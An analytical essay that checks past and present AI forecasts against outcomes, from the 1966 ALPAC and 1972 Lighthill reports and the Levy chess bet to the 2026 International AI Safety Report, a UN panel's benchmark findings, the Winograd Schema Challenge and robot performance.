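Unlike the first panel, a bolder panel would risk being wrong. Suppose it gave stalling a 10 per cent chance, slowing 20, continuing 50 and accelerating 20. It would score 0.34 if progress continued, much better than the first panel, and 1.14 if progress stalled, much worse.

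Bengio and colleagues argue that the uncertainty makes it essential to plan for several scenarios. This works well for measures that are worthwhile in all of them, such as better testing. It works less well for a measure that is worthwhile in only one, because the decision then depends on how likely that scenario is, not just on whether it is plausible. Suppose an inspectorate would cost £10 million and prevent £100 million of harm, but only if progress accelerated dramatically. It would be worth building if the chance of that were above 10 per cent. If the forecasts in the pilot study applied, the inspectorate would be justified at the experts' 20 per cent but not at the superforecasters' 8 per cent.

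In all four scenarios, even the fastest, robots in 2030 still mostly lag behind people at physical tasks they were not built specifically to do. If a general-purpose robot matched ordinary workers across many physical jobs by then, all four scenarios would be wrong on this point. That makes the forecast about robots the boldest in the set, although the OECD's experts presented it as a detail.

### The United Nations panel

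Resolution 79/325, which created the United Nations panel, limits it to non-military matters. The panel's task is to document scientific evidence, agreement and disagreement. Its 40 members serve three-year terms, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. In a press release of 1 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) called the panel's preliminary report the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

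Some of the panel's members also worked on the International AI Safety Report. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, and its members include Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, both senior advisers to the report. The panel also cites the report repeatedly and lists it twice in its references under different numbers. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate groups would be.

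In the United Nations report, the panel's findings on the speed of progress are firmer than those of February. It wrote that improvement in AI had not slowed down and was potentially accelerating. Its evidence included three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Best score by spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI | 8% | 45%, 16 months later |
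| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science questions | 36% in 2023 | About 95% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 19% in January 2025 | 88% |

The panel also used a combined index of about 40 benchmarks, on which the best systems had gained 15.3 points a year since April 2024, up from 8.1 before. The length of software task that leading systems could complete had been doubling every 4.6 months since October 2024, compared with every 6.6 months earlier. These figures are stronger evidence than any single benchmark, but a computer can mark most of the tasks. The panel still found weaknesses in reliability, factual accuracy, less common languages, multi-step projects and dealing with physical systems, nearly the same list as in February.

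Its outlook is harder to test than the OECD's because the panel gave no years for its forecasts. It expected early agents that could handle real-world tasks in the short term, systems capable of causal reasoning in the medium term, and self-improving agents with "exponential acceleration of the technology" in the long term.

The panel did not report any member's dissent, although its mandate included documenting disagreement. The disagreements it describes are mostly between outside researchers. For example, employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by about 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel took this as evidence that institutions shape the effects of AI. That is plausible, but the two studies also measured different groups of workers.

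Economic forecasts varied even more. Conservative estimates put AI's contribution to total factor productivity (growth in output that extra workers and equipment do not explain) at under 1 per cent over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold. The panel used a survey of economists and other experts as a midpoint, and reported that these experts expected AI to contribute about 1.2 per cent a year in the United States by 2030. In a footnote, however, the panel described the same 1.2 per cent as all growth in total factor productivity, which includes growth unrelated to AI. The midpoint may therefore credit AI with growth that would have happened anyway.

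At the launch, co-chair Ressa said that the risks to societies, security and the human species were too high, and that on its present course humanity would fail to realise the gains AI promises. The panel's joint text is more measured. It describes large benefits that depend on good governance, and risks that may become catastrophic. It is unclear how many of the other 38 members would have endorsed Ressa's statement.

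### How quickly the evidence aged

Bengio and colleagues released their report in February 2026, using evidence published before December 2025. That is fast for a document with over 100 contributors, but much of the evidence was older. Their range for improvements in training methods came from a 2024 study. They gave GPT-5's score on FrontierMath as about 25 per cent, although the best result had passed 40 per cent by the end of 2025.

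Their forecast for software tasks went out of date even faster. At an 80 per cent success rate, agents could complete tasks of about 30 minutes, and this length had been doubling roughly every seven months. They concluded that if the trend continued, systems could complete tasks of several hours by 2027. METR's result for the Mythos preview in May 2026 was already 3 hours 6 minutes. At the old rate, the roughly 2.6 doublings needed to reach that length from 30 minutes would have taken about 18 months, until about spring 2027. METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, which may explain part of the difference.

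The United Nations panel was more open about the problem in one passage. After citing the results on two-hour and eight-hour research tasks, it noted that systems had improved since then and that readers should treat the results as a lower bound. Writers of summaries could add a one-sentence note like this to any score more than a few months old.

### One forecast from 2026, checked

The February report cites a Forecasting Research Institute study in which experts gave even odds that AI would reach 55 per cent on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75 per cent by 2030. FrontierMath's problems were vetted by more than 60 mathematicians and are unpublished, so that models cannot have seen the answers. The best systems scored under 2 per cent when the benchmark came out in 2024.

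The United Nations panel's figure of 88 per cent is above both marks. If that figure is taken at face value, AI had passed the middle forecast for 2030 within about three months of the February report's release.

The two figures may cover different problems. The panel's score is for three tiers of difficulty, whereas the forecast mentions only undergraduate-level problems. Bengio and colleagues describe about a quarter of the benchmark as olympiad level, half as graduate level and a quarter as research level. If the forecast was about the easiest quarter, a system could in theory score 88 per cent overall and still do poorly on those problems. If the 12 problems it missed in every 100 were all among the 25 easiest, it would have solved 13 of those 25, or 52 per cent. But even a system with uneven abilities is very unlikely to solve every research-level problem while failing nearly half the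 easy ones, so the score on the easier problems was almost certainly above 75 per cent.

Testing conditions may also have differed. The panel charted the best published scores, while the February report used evaluations by Epoch AI, an independent research group. A company testing its own model can give it more computing time or better tools. This could explain a gap of a few points, but hardly one between 25 and 88 per cent.

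The experts were therefore much too cautious about this benchmark, but their forecast was not strictly wrong, because even odds of reaching 75 per cent by 2030 leave plenty of room for reaching it earlier. Readers would need the rest of the distribution to judge how badly the experts missed, and Bengio and colleagues printed only the middle estimates. If the experts had given a 10 per cent chance of reaching 75 per cent by the end of 2026, the result would be a moderate surprise. If they had given a 1 per cent chance, it would be strong evidence that they misunderstood how fast AI was improving at mathematics.

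The FrontierMath result is also weak evidence of ability in other subjects. The writers warned in the same passage that experts disagreed on whether gains in reasoning would spread beyond mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and train models on the correct ones. Testing whether they do would require scores from fields such as law or laboratory science, where people have to check the answers.

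## What became of the tasks said to be out of reach

The forecasts of 1966 and 1972 are at least half a century old and can now be judged, but a forecast from February 2026 is hard to judge within the year. ALPAC's forecast covers only the few years after 1966, and Lighthill's undated forecasts run to 2000. A task counts as done once an organisation or the public relied on a machine for it, usually years after the first laboratory demonstration.

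| Task | Forecast | When machines did it | Method | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating scientific papers without editing | ALPAC: not in immediate prospect | From about 2006, much better from 2016 | Learning from translated texts | Held until its date |
| Translation on many subjects that customers will pay for | Lighthill: poor prospects | 1970s, for rough output | Hand-written rules and dictionaries | Failed for rough output, held until 2000 for good output |
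| Reading handwriting | Lighthill: out of reach | 1996–97 | Neural networks trained on examples | Failed |
| Recognising ordinary speech | Lighthill: only very small vocabularies | 1997 for dictation, about 2017 for conversation | Statistics, then neural networks | Failed for dictation, held until 2000 for conversation |
| Conversing on many subjects | Lighthill: perhaps out of practical reach | 2022 | Language models | Held until its date |
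| Teaching in ordinary language | Lighthill: not in the 1970s | 2023 | Language models | Held until its date |
| Learning over a large body of knowledge | Lighthill: not in the 20th century | 2020–22 | Language models | Held until its date |
| Proving theorems | Lighthill: gains by 1997 from watching mathematicians | 1996 | General search on faster computers | Failed, because the gains came another way |
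| Reading cervical smears | Lighthill: now achievable by conventional methods | 1998 | Image measurement and trained classifiers | Came true late |
| Factory assembly | Lighthill: among the most promising areas to 1997 | 1980s, for circuit boards | Specialised machines | Came true in part |
| Modelling the brain and mind | Lighthill: substantial advances by 1997 | 1980s | Networks of simulated nerve cells | Came true, but loosely worded |
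| Showing that a planning program's output must be acceptable | Lighthill: always difficult | Not yet | None | Held so far |
| Copying the brain's ability to organise itself | Lighthill: perhaps never | Disputed | Disputed | Untestable |
| AI as one field | Lighthill: splits by 1997 | 1990s | Not applicable | Came true, then reversed |
| All-purpose intelligence | Lighthill's correspondents: possible in the 1980s | Not by 1990 | None | Failed |
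| Machines beyond human intelligence | Lighthill's correspondents: possible by 2000 | Not by 2000 | None | Failed |
| Beating the chess master David Levy | McCarthy and Michie: by 1978 | 1989 | Fast search | Failed |

Lighthill was wrong about some tasks that looked easy to specify, but right about the general ones. He was too hopeful about cervical smears, writing in 1972 that automatic analysis now seemed achievable. American regulators approved a machine for first screening in 1998, and in a large British trial reported in 2011, staff working with machines missed more abnormalities than staff working without them.

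### Chess

Lighthill made no forecast about chess but offered it as a test of the optimists' claims. In 1968 two of those optimists, McCarthy and Michie, each bet David Levy, a Scottish international master, £250 that a computer would beat him in a match within ten years. McCarthy wrote in his reply to Lighthill that he would be disappointed to lose the bet, but not extremely surprised. In 1978 Levy beat Chess 4.7, the leading program, by 3½ games to 1½.

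McCarthy thought that a program would need more than better search to play chess at master level. It would have to recognise general patterns, such as a rook and an advanced pawn working together, solve a simplified version of the position and apply the answer to the real one. Programs reached master strength without doing this. Belle, a Bell Laboratories machine with purpose-built chess circuits, examined about 160,000 positions a second and earned an American master's rating in 1983. Deep Thought, a faster machine from Carnegie Mellon University, beat Levy 4–0 in 1989. Its designers later built Deep Blue at IBM.

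Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second in its 1997 match with Kasparov, or 36 billion in three minutes. With 35 legal moves in each position, that is enough to look almost seven moves ahead without pruning and almost 14 with perfect pruning. Deep Blue averaged about 12 and followed forcing lines much further. It could win without searching to the end of the game, as long as it looked further ahead than Kasparov or made fewer mistakes.

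### Handwriting and speech

In 1968, Japan's post office had machines that read handwritten postcodes, four years before Lighthill called handwriting out of reach. They read only single digits written in boxes on the envelope. Reading whole words in ordinary handwriting was much harder, because letters run together and people form them differently.

The National Academy of Sciences committee had noted that post offices stood to save far more from character recognition than translators did, and post offices and banks became its main early customers. At AT&T, Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a neural network, a program made of layers of simulated nerve cells, on tens of thousands of labelled digits. For each image, the training procedure compared the network's answer with the correct one and slightly adjusted the connection strengths to reduce the error, so nobody had to describe the shape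 of each digit. Banks began using cheque readers based on this work in 1996, and by 1998 they were reading several million cheques a day.

The US Postal Service started using machines to read whole handwritten addresses in 1997. The machines' designers simplified the problem by using a list of real addresses. Once a machine had read the postcode and house number, it had to choose only among the few streets where that combination existed. It passed doubtful envelopes to clerks. The forecast therefore failed about three years before its latest possible date.

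The best programs now misread about one isolated digit in 500. Continuous handwriting is harder. A 2021 Microsoft system got about 3 per cent of characters wrong on a standard collection of English handwriting. If errors were independent, about one five-letter word in seven would contain a mistake (1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14 per cent). Errors tend to cluster in badly written words, so the true share is lower, but it is still too high for a medical record that nobody checks.

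In speech recognition, Lighthill thought that programs could learn from many speakers only if the vocabulary was as small as the ten digits. In 1976, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy program handled 1,011 words, but only in sentences that followed a restricted grammar. The method that overtook his forecast treats recognition as a question of probability. A program looks for the sequence of words that maximises

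P(sounds | words) × P(words)

The first term is the probability that someone saying those words would produce the recorded sounds, which engineers estimate from recordings with transcripts. The second is the probability that anyone would say those words at all, which they estimate from large collections of text. With the second term, a program can choose correctly between two phrases that sound identical.

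AT&T put a recogniser for five phrases into its telephone network in 1992. Dragon's 1997 dictation program let customers speak continuously, with a working vocabulary of more than 20,000 words, although they had to train it on their own voices first. Conversation took longer to recognise accurately. In 2017, systems from IBM and Microsoft got a little over 5 per cent of the words wrong in recorded telephone calls, close to the error rate of professional transcribers.

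Speech recognition still makes mistakes outside such tests. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a translation contest whose organisers used OpenAI's Whisper model to transcribe clips from online videos. Whisper sometimes invented text or left out punctuation, and it almost never punctuated Japanese. The clips were the hardest material to translate, and the organisers thought recognition errors were the likely reason.

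### Translation

In 1970 the US Air Force replaced the system that ALPAC had studied with Systran, a program with hand-written dictionaries and rules. The European Commission bought Systran in 1976. From 1977, a program called Météo translated Canadian weather forecasts from English into French. Its output needed little editing because forecasters use few words and few kinds of sentence. Météo fits Lighthill's view that success comes from detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. Systran fits it less well, since customers paid for rough output on many subjects.

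The ALPAC committee made another forecast in an appendix, suggesting that people might do "cheap, hasty, and truncated jobs" better than machines. It reasoned that a person who has understood a text goes straight to fairly grammatical English, while a program works through one ungrammatical version after another. Machines turned out to be better suited to these jobs. In 1997 the search company AltaVista offered Systran free on the web, and cheap, hasty translation became the main public use of the technology. Readers accepted bad grammar because the translation was immediate and free.

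Better quality came from data. In the late 1980s, IBM researchers who had worked on speech recognition applied the same formula to translation. For a Russian sentence *r*, the program looks for the English sentence *e* that maximises

P(*e*) × P(*r* | *e*)

The first term measures how natural the English is, and the second how well it accounts for the Russian. Suppose the word that came out as "onion/bow" in ALPAC's samples appears in a list of plants. Suppose also that translated texts give a probability of 0.9 that a Russian would use this word for an onion and 0.5 for a bow, and that "onion" is 1,000 times as common as "bow" in English lists of vegetables. The program then chooses "onion", because 0.9 × 1,000 is 1,800 times as large as 0.5. These figures are invented, but a real program gets its figures by counting, without any rule that onions are plants.

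IBM could build a statistical translation program for French because the Canadian parliament published its debates in both English and French. Google launched a statistical translation service in 2006 and began replacing it with neural networks in 2016. The older programs translated short phrases and then fitted them together, whereas a neural network takes account of the whole sentence each time it chooses a word. Google reported that the change reduced errors by an average of 60 per cent on simple, isolated sentences.

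Kocmi and colleagues ran the best recent comparison of machine and human translation. Professional annotators marked the errors in translations of whole passages for 15 language pairs. The professional human translation was in the top group for only six pairs, and the evaluation could not separate the members of that group. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the other systems for 14 pairs. The organisers had made the test harder than usual by choosing news, speech and social media texts that a program predicted would be difficult to translate.

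The contest also supported John Carroll's distrust of mechanical measures of quality, which dates from ALPAC's rating experiment. In 2025 Shy-hunyuan-MT came first by automatic scoring in every language pair but one, but human judges ranked it considerably lower. In WMT (2026), the organisers planned to stop using automatic scores to eliminate weak systems from the next contest and to have people judge nearly all entries.

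ALPAC's forecast was about scientific papers, which the 2025 contest left out because the organisers wanted texts that annotators could judge without special knowledge. But the result is strong evidence that the forecast no longer holds, since scientific prose has difficult terms but standard grammar, and scientists could already make sense of crude translations in the 1960s. The committee required, at a minimum, useful text with no human help. It also described a more ambitious goal, English "ultimately indistinguishable from text written by an American scientist", and it is less certain that machines reliably meet that goal for long papers.

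The committee thought machines were probably unsuitable for literature and for diplomatic texts that need very high quality. Literary texts were the easiest in the 2025 contest, but the English sample was two chapters of an amateur story posted online, and the organisers had too little literary material to select the hard passages. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well machines would handle published novels.

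Translation quality is worst in languages with little written text online. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon compared ChatGPT with an older dedicated translation system on about 200 languages. ChatGPT did worse on 84 per cent of them, and was especially weak on African languages. Newer models have improved, and Kocmi and colleagues added Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, and Bhojpuri, spoken in India and Nepal, to the shared task. The top-ranked system in such a language may still translate poorly, because the ranking only compares systems with each other. Even in widely used languages, the organisers found weaknesses with unusual spelling, specialist terms and grammatical gender. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) had made a similar judgement in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. They wrote in its subtitle that the era of large language models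 had arrived but that machine translation remained unsolved.

### Mathematics

Lighthill approved of the way mathematicians already used ordinary programs to check the cases that a proof left over. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used this method to prove the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their program checked well over a thousand cases.

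He was much less impressed by programs that looked for the proof themselves. Many used resolution, a rule that combines two statements by cancelling a part that appears in one and is negated in the other. From "it is raining or the match is on" and "it is not raining or the road is wet", resolution gives "the match is on or the road is wet". To prove a claim, the program adds the claim's negation to the known facts and keeps combining statements until it reaches a contradiction. With 100 statements there are 4,950 pairs to try. If every pair gave a new statement, the next round would have 5,050 statements and about 12.7 million pairs.

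Lighthill expected progress to come from closer observation of how mathematicians work, but the best-known success of the next 25 years came from the kind of general search he had dismissed. In 1996, at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, William McCune's program EQP ran for about eight days and settled the Robbins problem, an algebra question open since the 1930s. The program did not imitate a mathematician, though McCune had chosen the limits on its search.

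The later advances combined learned models with programs that check proofs. In a proof assistant such as Lean, each step is written in a formal language and verified by a small program. A learned model can propose steps freely because the checker rejects the invalid ones. Stanford HAI records that AI scored 28 points out of 42, a silver medal, at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and 35, a gold, in 2025. The 2024 systems needed people to translate the problems into formal language and took up to three days on some of them. In 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Think read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours.

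| Result | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem, 1976 | Mathematicians, and a proof assistant in 2005 |
| Robbins problem, 1996 | Mathematicians and other programs |
| Olympiad silver, 2024 | Lean for most of the proofs, and two mathematicians who marked them |
| Olympiad gold, 2025 | The competition's own markers |
| A problem of Paul Erdős's about factorials, January 2026 | Lean and outside mathematicians |
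| 88 per cent on FrontierMath, spring 2026 | Automatic comparison with the known answers |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found the argument for the Erdős problem after some feedback on a first attempt, and a system from the company Harmonic turned it into a Lean proof. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches what Erdős meant and that nobody had already published the answer. FrontierMath provides weaker evidence about reasoning, because a model can reach the right number by a faulty argument.

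### How learning got around the combinatorial explosion

Go seemed the game most likely to defeat computers through combinatorial explosion. A player has about 250 legal moves each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so there are roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible games, compared with the usual estimate of 10¹²³ for chess. Nobody had found a good formula for scoring a go position, because a stone's value can depend on the whole board. McCarthy thought a successful go program would certainly have to divide a position into separate problems and combine the answers.

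AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. It used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. DeepMind trained the first network on about 30 million positions from strong players' games until it predicted the player's next move 57 per cent of the time, then improved it by having it play against itself. DeepMind trained the second on 30 million positions from AlphaGo's games against itself.

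The program then explored possible continuations one at a time, choosing at each position the move with the highest value of

average result so far + *c* × suggested probability × √(visits to the position) ÷ (1 + visits to the move)

The constant *c* sets how much the program explores. Suppose *c* is 1 and the program has visited a position 100 times. Move A has a suggested probability of 0.40, 60 visits and an average result of 0.55, so its value is 0.55 + 0.40 × 10 ÷ 61, or about 0.62. Move B has a probability of 0.10, nine visits and an average of 0.50, so its value is 0.50 + 0.10 × 10 ÷ 10, or 0.60. The program tries A again. If A's average fell to 0.52, its value would drop below 0.59 and the program would switch to B. The program would almost never try a move with a suggested probability of 0.001.

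Searching six moves ahead in Go means examining about 244 trillion sequences if the program considers all 250 legal moves at each turn, but only 15,625 if it considers five promising ones. AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. At the end of each line it searched, AlphaGo combined the value network's estimate of who would win with the result of a quickly played-out game, so the search itself did not have to reach the end of the game.

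AlphaGo still learned partly from human games. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from the rules alone, played itself for three days and beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. A related program, AlphaZero, learned chess in the same way, though Lighthill had reported that researchers did not consider learning programs applicable to the game. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. A program had now created its own heuristics, a problem with no solution in sight when Sutherland wrote in 1972. But it had done so only for games with exact rules, where it could play itself millions of times and the result was always clear.

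Language models avoid the combinatorial explosion in a different way. Training spreads what a neural network learns across the strengths of its connections, and the network answers without searching through combinations of facts one at a time. It does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each word it writes, whatever the question, and doubling its size about doubles that arithmetic. The drawback is that the answer is an estimate and may be wrong.

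The combinatorial explosion still prevents computers from solving many problems exactly. Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta proved in 2007 that perfect play in draughts leads to a draw, after computations that had begun in 1989. Chess has far too many positions to solve this way. A search guided by learned judgement also needs some sign that it is getting closer to a solution. Modern encryption uses keys with at least 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values, and a good cipher gives no clue that one wrong key is closer than another to the right one.

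Strong play does not guarantee correct play. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human, in 14 of 15 games. He slowly surrounded a group of its stones while drawing its moves to other parts of the board, exploiting a weakness that researchers had found by training another program to beat it. This bears on Lighthill's forecast about planning programs, because a planner can win almost every game even though nobody can prove that it will win the next one.

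### General-purpose systems

Lighthill's forecast about general learning systems held, because in 2000 each successful learning program still did only one job. That began to change in 2012, when a network trained by Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto got 15 per cent of a large set of photographs wrong, against 26 per cent for the best competitor. Similar networks soon improved speech recognition and translation. Networks trained to predict text then gained many abilities at once, because predicting the next word can require grammar, facts or arithmetic.

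Lighthill's forecast held until GPT-3 in 2020, if the standard is a system that learns from a large body of text and then handles many kinds of task. If ordinary people must also be able to rely on the system for many purposes, the forecast held until around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Both dates are at least 20 years after his deadline.

Lighthill was right partly because computers were too slow, a reason he did not give. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 2000, ASCI White in California, did about 4.9 × 10¹² a second on the standard test, so the training would have taken it about 2,000 years. Even someone who had known the method in 1972 could not have used it before 2000. Lighthill thought faster computers would help little, which is true of blind search but not of learning from data.

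Lighthill's critics were also wrong about how machines would come to do these tasks. McCarthy wrote that most AI researchers thought they would have to get much further with representing knowledge in programs before machines could acquire it automatically. Neural networks instead formed their own representations as they learned. McCarthy also thought it implausible that groups of simulated nerve cells would learn much without some additional organisation. He was closer to the truth there, since people had to invent the organisation of modern networks, including their layers and especially the transformer design.

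McCarthy was more accurate about general schemes. He complained that every so often somebody announced a scheme that could handle any problem once people supplied the knowledge, and published a date for its success. He expected such schemes to keep appearing and thought one would most likely prove adequate eventually. He asked only that their inventors express their hopes more cautiously.

### The optimists of 1972

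Some correspondents cited in Lighthill and colleagues hoped for an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and for machines more intelligent than people by 2000. Those hopes proved less accurate than Lighthill's own forecast. No all-purpose intelligence appeared in the 1980s, when the leading AI programs were expert systems, each with a few thousand hand-written rules about one subject. One at the computer maker DEC could only check customers' orders for missing parts. By 2000, machines exceeded people at chess and arithmetic, but no machine came near them in general intelligence.

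The letters described possibilities, and Lighthill did not print them, so their writers might object that they had never promised anything. But when a scientist offers a possibility as a reason to fund research, it is in practice a forecast. Lighthill's opponents in the debate had also committed themselves in the chess bet, which they lost by 11 years even though it was about a single game with exact rules.

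An official who believed the optimists in 1972 would have overestimated what funding could achieve before 2000. Believing Lighthill would have been a smaller mistake, but it would have meant not expecting machines to read cheques and envelopes commercially by then, and British researchers might otherwise have had a share in those inventions. The optimists' dates were about 30 years too early for general systems that converse and write. Whether machines have since passed human intelligence depends on which abilities people count.

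### Whether the field split

Lighthill expected AI to split by 1997, as its useful parts joined engineering, psychology and biology. By then, specialists in vision, speech, robotics and language had their own conferences and often their own mathematical methods. Speech researchers had more in common with statisticians than with people who wrote theorem provers, and many avoided the term "artificial intelligence". The forecast was largely right, although general AI societies and conferences survived.

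After 2012, neural networks became the standard method for images, speech and translation within a few years. From 2017 the transformer spread from language to most other areas of AI, so someone who had learned to train one kind of model could work on several subjects.

Lighthill put studies of networks of nerve cells in category C, brain research, which he wanted to keep, and wrote that speculative theorists probably had a real role there. In 1986 the psychologist David Rumelhart, with Hinton and Ronald Williams, showed that a simple method of correcting errors could train networks with several layers, and engineers in category A used it to read cheques. This learning method reunited the field by connecting categories A and C. The idea had come from category C and owed little to the robots and blocks worlds of category B.

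Hinton began his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1972, the year of Lighthill's survey. His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, was one of the scientists who commented on the survey. Longuet-Higgins had worked on neural networks himself, but according to Hinton, Winograd's program about coloured blocks won him over and he urged Hinton to give networks up.

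## What became of the limits on common sense, bodies and feelings

A claim that machines cannot do something in principle is refuted once a machine does it. By late 2026, language models were a fairly good counterexample to the claimed limit on common sense in written language. Robots had provided a counterexample for driving but not for housework. The evidence on feelings is mixed.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

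Terry Winograd's doctoral thesis, which Lighthill discussed in his postscript, contained an example that later became the model for a standard test of common sense. In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers must use what they know about councils and protests to work out who "they" are.

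Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, proposed in 2010 that researchers test programs on pairs like this. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), a retrospective by Kocijan, Davis and colleagues who worked on the test, explains that the two sentences may differ by only a word or two and that simple associations between words must not give the answer away. The rules exclude "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", because a program could work out who "they" are just by knowing that pills cannot be pregnant.

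The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so that simple tricks don't work. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun gives the same answer to both sentences, so it is right about only one and will average 50 per cent.

The test uses many sentences that draw on different kinds of knowledge, which is close to what Bar-Hillel's "box in the pen" argument requires. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote 89 pairs in the summer of 2010, at about three an hour. The standard set grew to 285 sentences, and many researchers use only the first 273.

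No program did much better than chance in the 2016 contest. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first score above chance on the standard set was 57.1 per cent, in 2018. Someone guessing would do that well about once in a hundred attempts. Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student at Oxford, and his colleagues reached 72.5 per cent in May 2019, and another group reached 90.1 per cent that November.

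All the high scores came from language models. Researchers had trained the models to fill in missing words in large amounts of text, and then trained them further on similar pronoun problems, using tens of thousands of problems for the best result. To answer a question, the program replaced the pronoun with each candidate and picked the version to which the model gave the higher probability. The program had no body, and nobody had typed in facts about councils or violence.

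Kocijan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that solving the test does not show common sense. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would produce clever techniques that solved it "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". The test was also harder to keep free of giveaways than its designers expected, since it is difficult to prove that no pattern of words in a huge collection of text reveals an answer. The sentences were also public, so later models may have seen them, as OpenAI found with GPT-3.

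These are good reasons to distrust the exact scores, but they do not show that Bar-Hillel was right. He had expected any trick to fail on the next example, and the models went on solving new ones. The group that scored 90.1 per cent had also written about 44,000 new problems and removed those that word associations could solve. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 87.5 per cent of a test set drawn from these problems, against 94 per cent for people. Bar-Hillel's defenders could still say that language models fall under the exception he made for programs that learn.

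### Clocks and disguised blocks

The remaining failures are odd. The clock-reading result that Stanford HAI reports comes from ClockBench, which has 720 questions about 180 clock designs. In March 2026 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, read about half the clocks correctly. The next best read 39.4 per cent correctly, and the weakest of the 15 models listed read 8.9 per cent. When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours.

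The models can explain how a clock works, so the problem is in reading the picture. In one study, further training on 5,000 artificial clock images improved models' performance on familiar styles but not on photographs, or on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. Models that confused the hour and minute hands also became worse at judging which way a hand pointed. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found another cause of errors. Many models tend to answer "10:10" whatever the clock shows, probably because advertisers often photograph clocks at that time.

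Newer models probably read clocks better. *It's Always 10:10* (2026), an October study of image generators, used GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude models to read the clocks in the generated images. It asked them where each hand pointed rather than what time it was, which avoids part of the problem. In November, *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) used GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, alongside a program built for reading clocks, to tell the time from generated clocks. Researchers would be unlikely to use models that they expected to be wrong half the time. But this evidence is indirect, and two models can agree because they make the same mistake.

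Planning shows a different weakness. Stanford HAI reports results from a test of 360 planning problems, some of them about stacking blocks, as in Winograd's imaginary world. GPT-5 solved 205, and LAMA, a conventional program that searches for a plan, solved 204. When the words in the descriptions were scrambled and the problems otherwise left unchanged, LAMA still solved 204 but GPT-5 solved only 152, so part of GPT-5's success came from familiar words. The drop is poor evidence that GPT-5 lacks common sense, because people would probably also do worse if the objects had nonsense names. It does show that GPT-5's plans are less dependable than a search program's when the wording is strange.

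### What machines without bodies know about the physical world

The Winograd results count against Dreyfus's argument that understanding requires a body, because several of the sentences depend on size, support or line of sight. Video-generating programs provide further evidence. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested their Veo 3 model on 62 kinds of task and on measurements that used more than 18,000 videos. Veo 3 had learned from recordings, without touching anything, yet it could imitate how objects float and find its way through mazes, though nobody had trained it to do either.

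Veo 3's knowledge is patchy. In early 2026 it had the best total score, 66.7 per cent, on VBench-2.0, a benchmark that rates videos partly on physics and common sense. But Dreyfus's argument depends on the claim that understanding requires a body, so a machine that learns a fair amount without one is already a problem for the argument.

### Robots at work and at home

Action has gone more slowly, except on the road. Stanford HAI collected these results:

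| Machine or test | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RLBench, 18 short tasks such as stacking | Simulation | 89.4% success, up from about 48% in 2022 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K, household chores | Simulated homes | 12.4% of chores finished; about 26% with credit for partial work |
| Figure 02, a robot of human shape | One BMW plant | Over 90,000 parts loaded in 11 months |
| Waymo taxis | Five American cities | About 450,000 trips a week in late 2025 |
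| Apollo Go taxis | China | About 11 million driverless rides in 2025 |

Stanford HAI's summary says robots succeed in 12 per cent of "real household tasks". The tasks are real in that people named them in surveys as chores they would like a robot to do, but the robots attempted them in a simulation.

Stanford HAI attributes the gap between 89.4 and 12.4 per cent to the difference between a tidy laboratory and a messy home, but the length of the tasks could account for much of it. If a robot succeeds at each step 89.4 per cent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will complete an 18-step chore 0.894¹⁸, or about 13 per cent, of the time. The assumption is crude, since a good robot notices that it has dropped a cup and picks it up again. But the calculation suggests that robots need to become much better at recovering, and that a small gain on each step would greatly improve the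 result. At 98 per cent a step, the same chore would succeed 70 per cent of the time.

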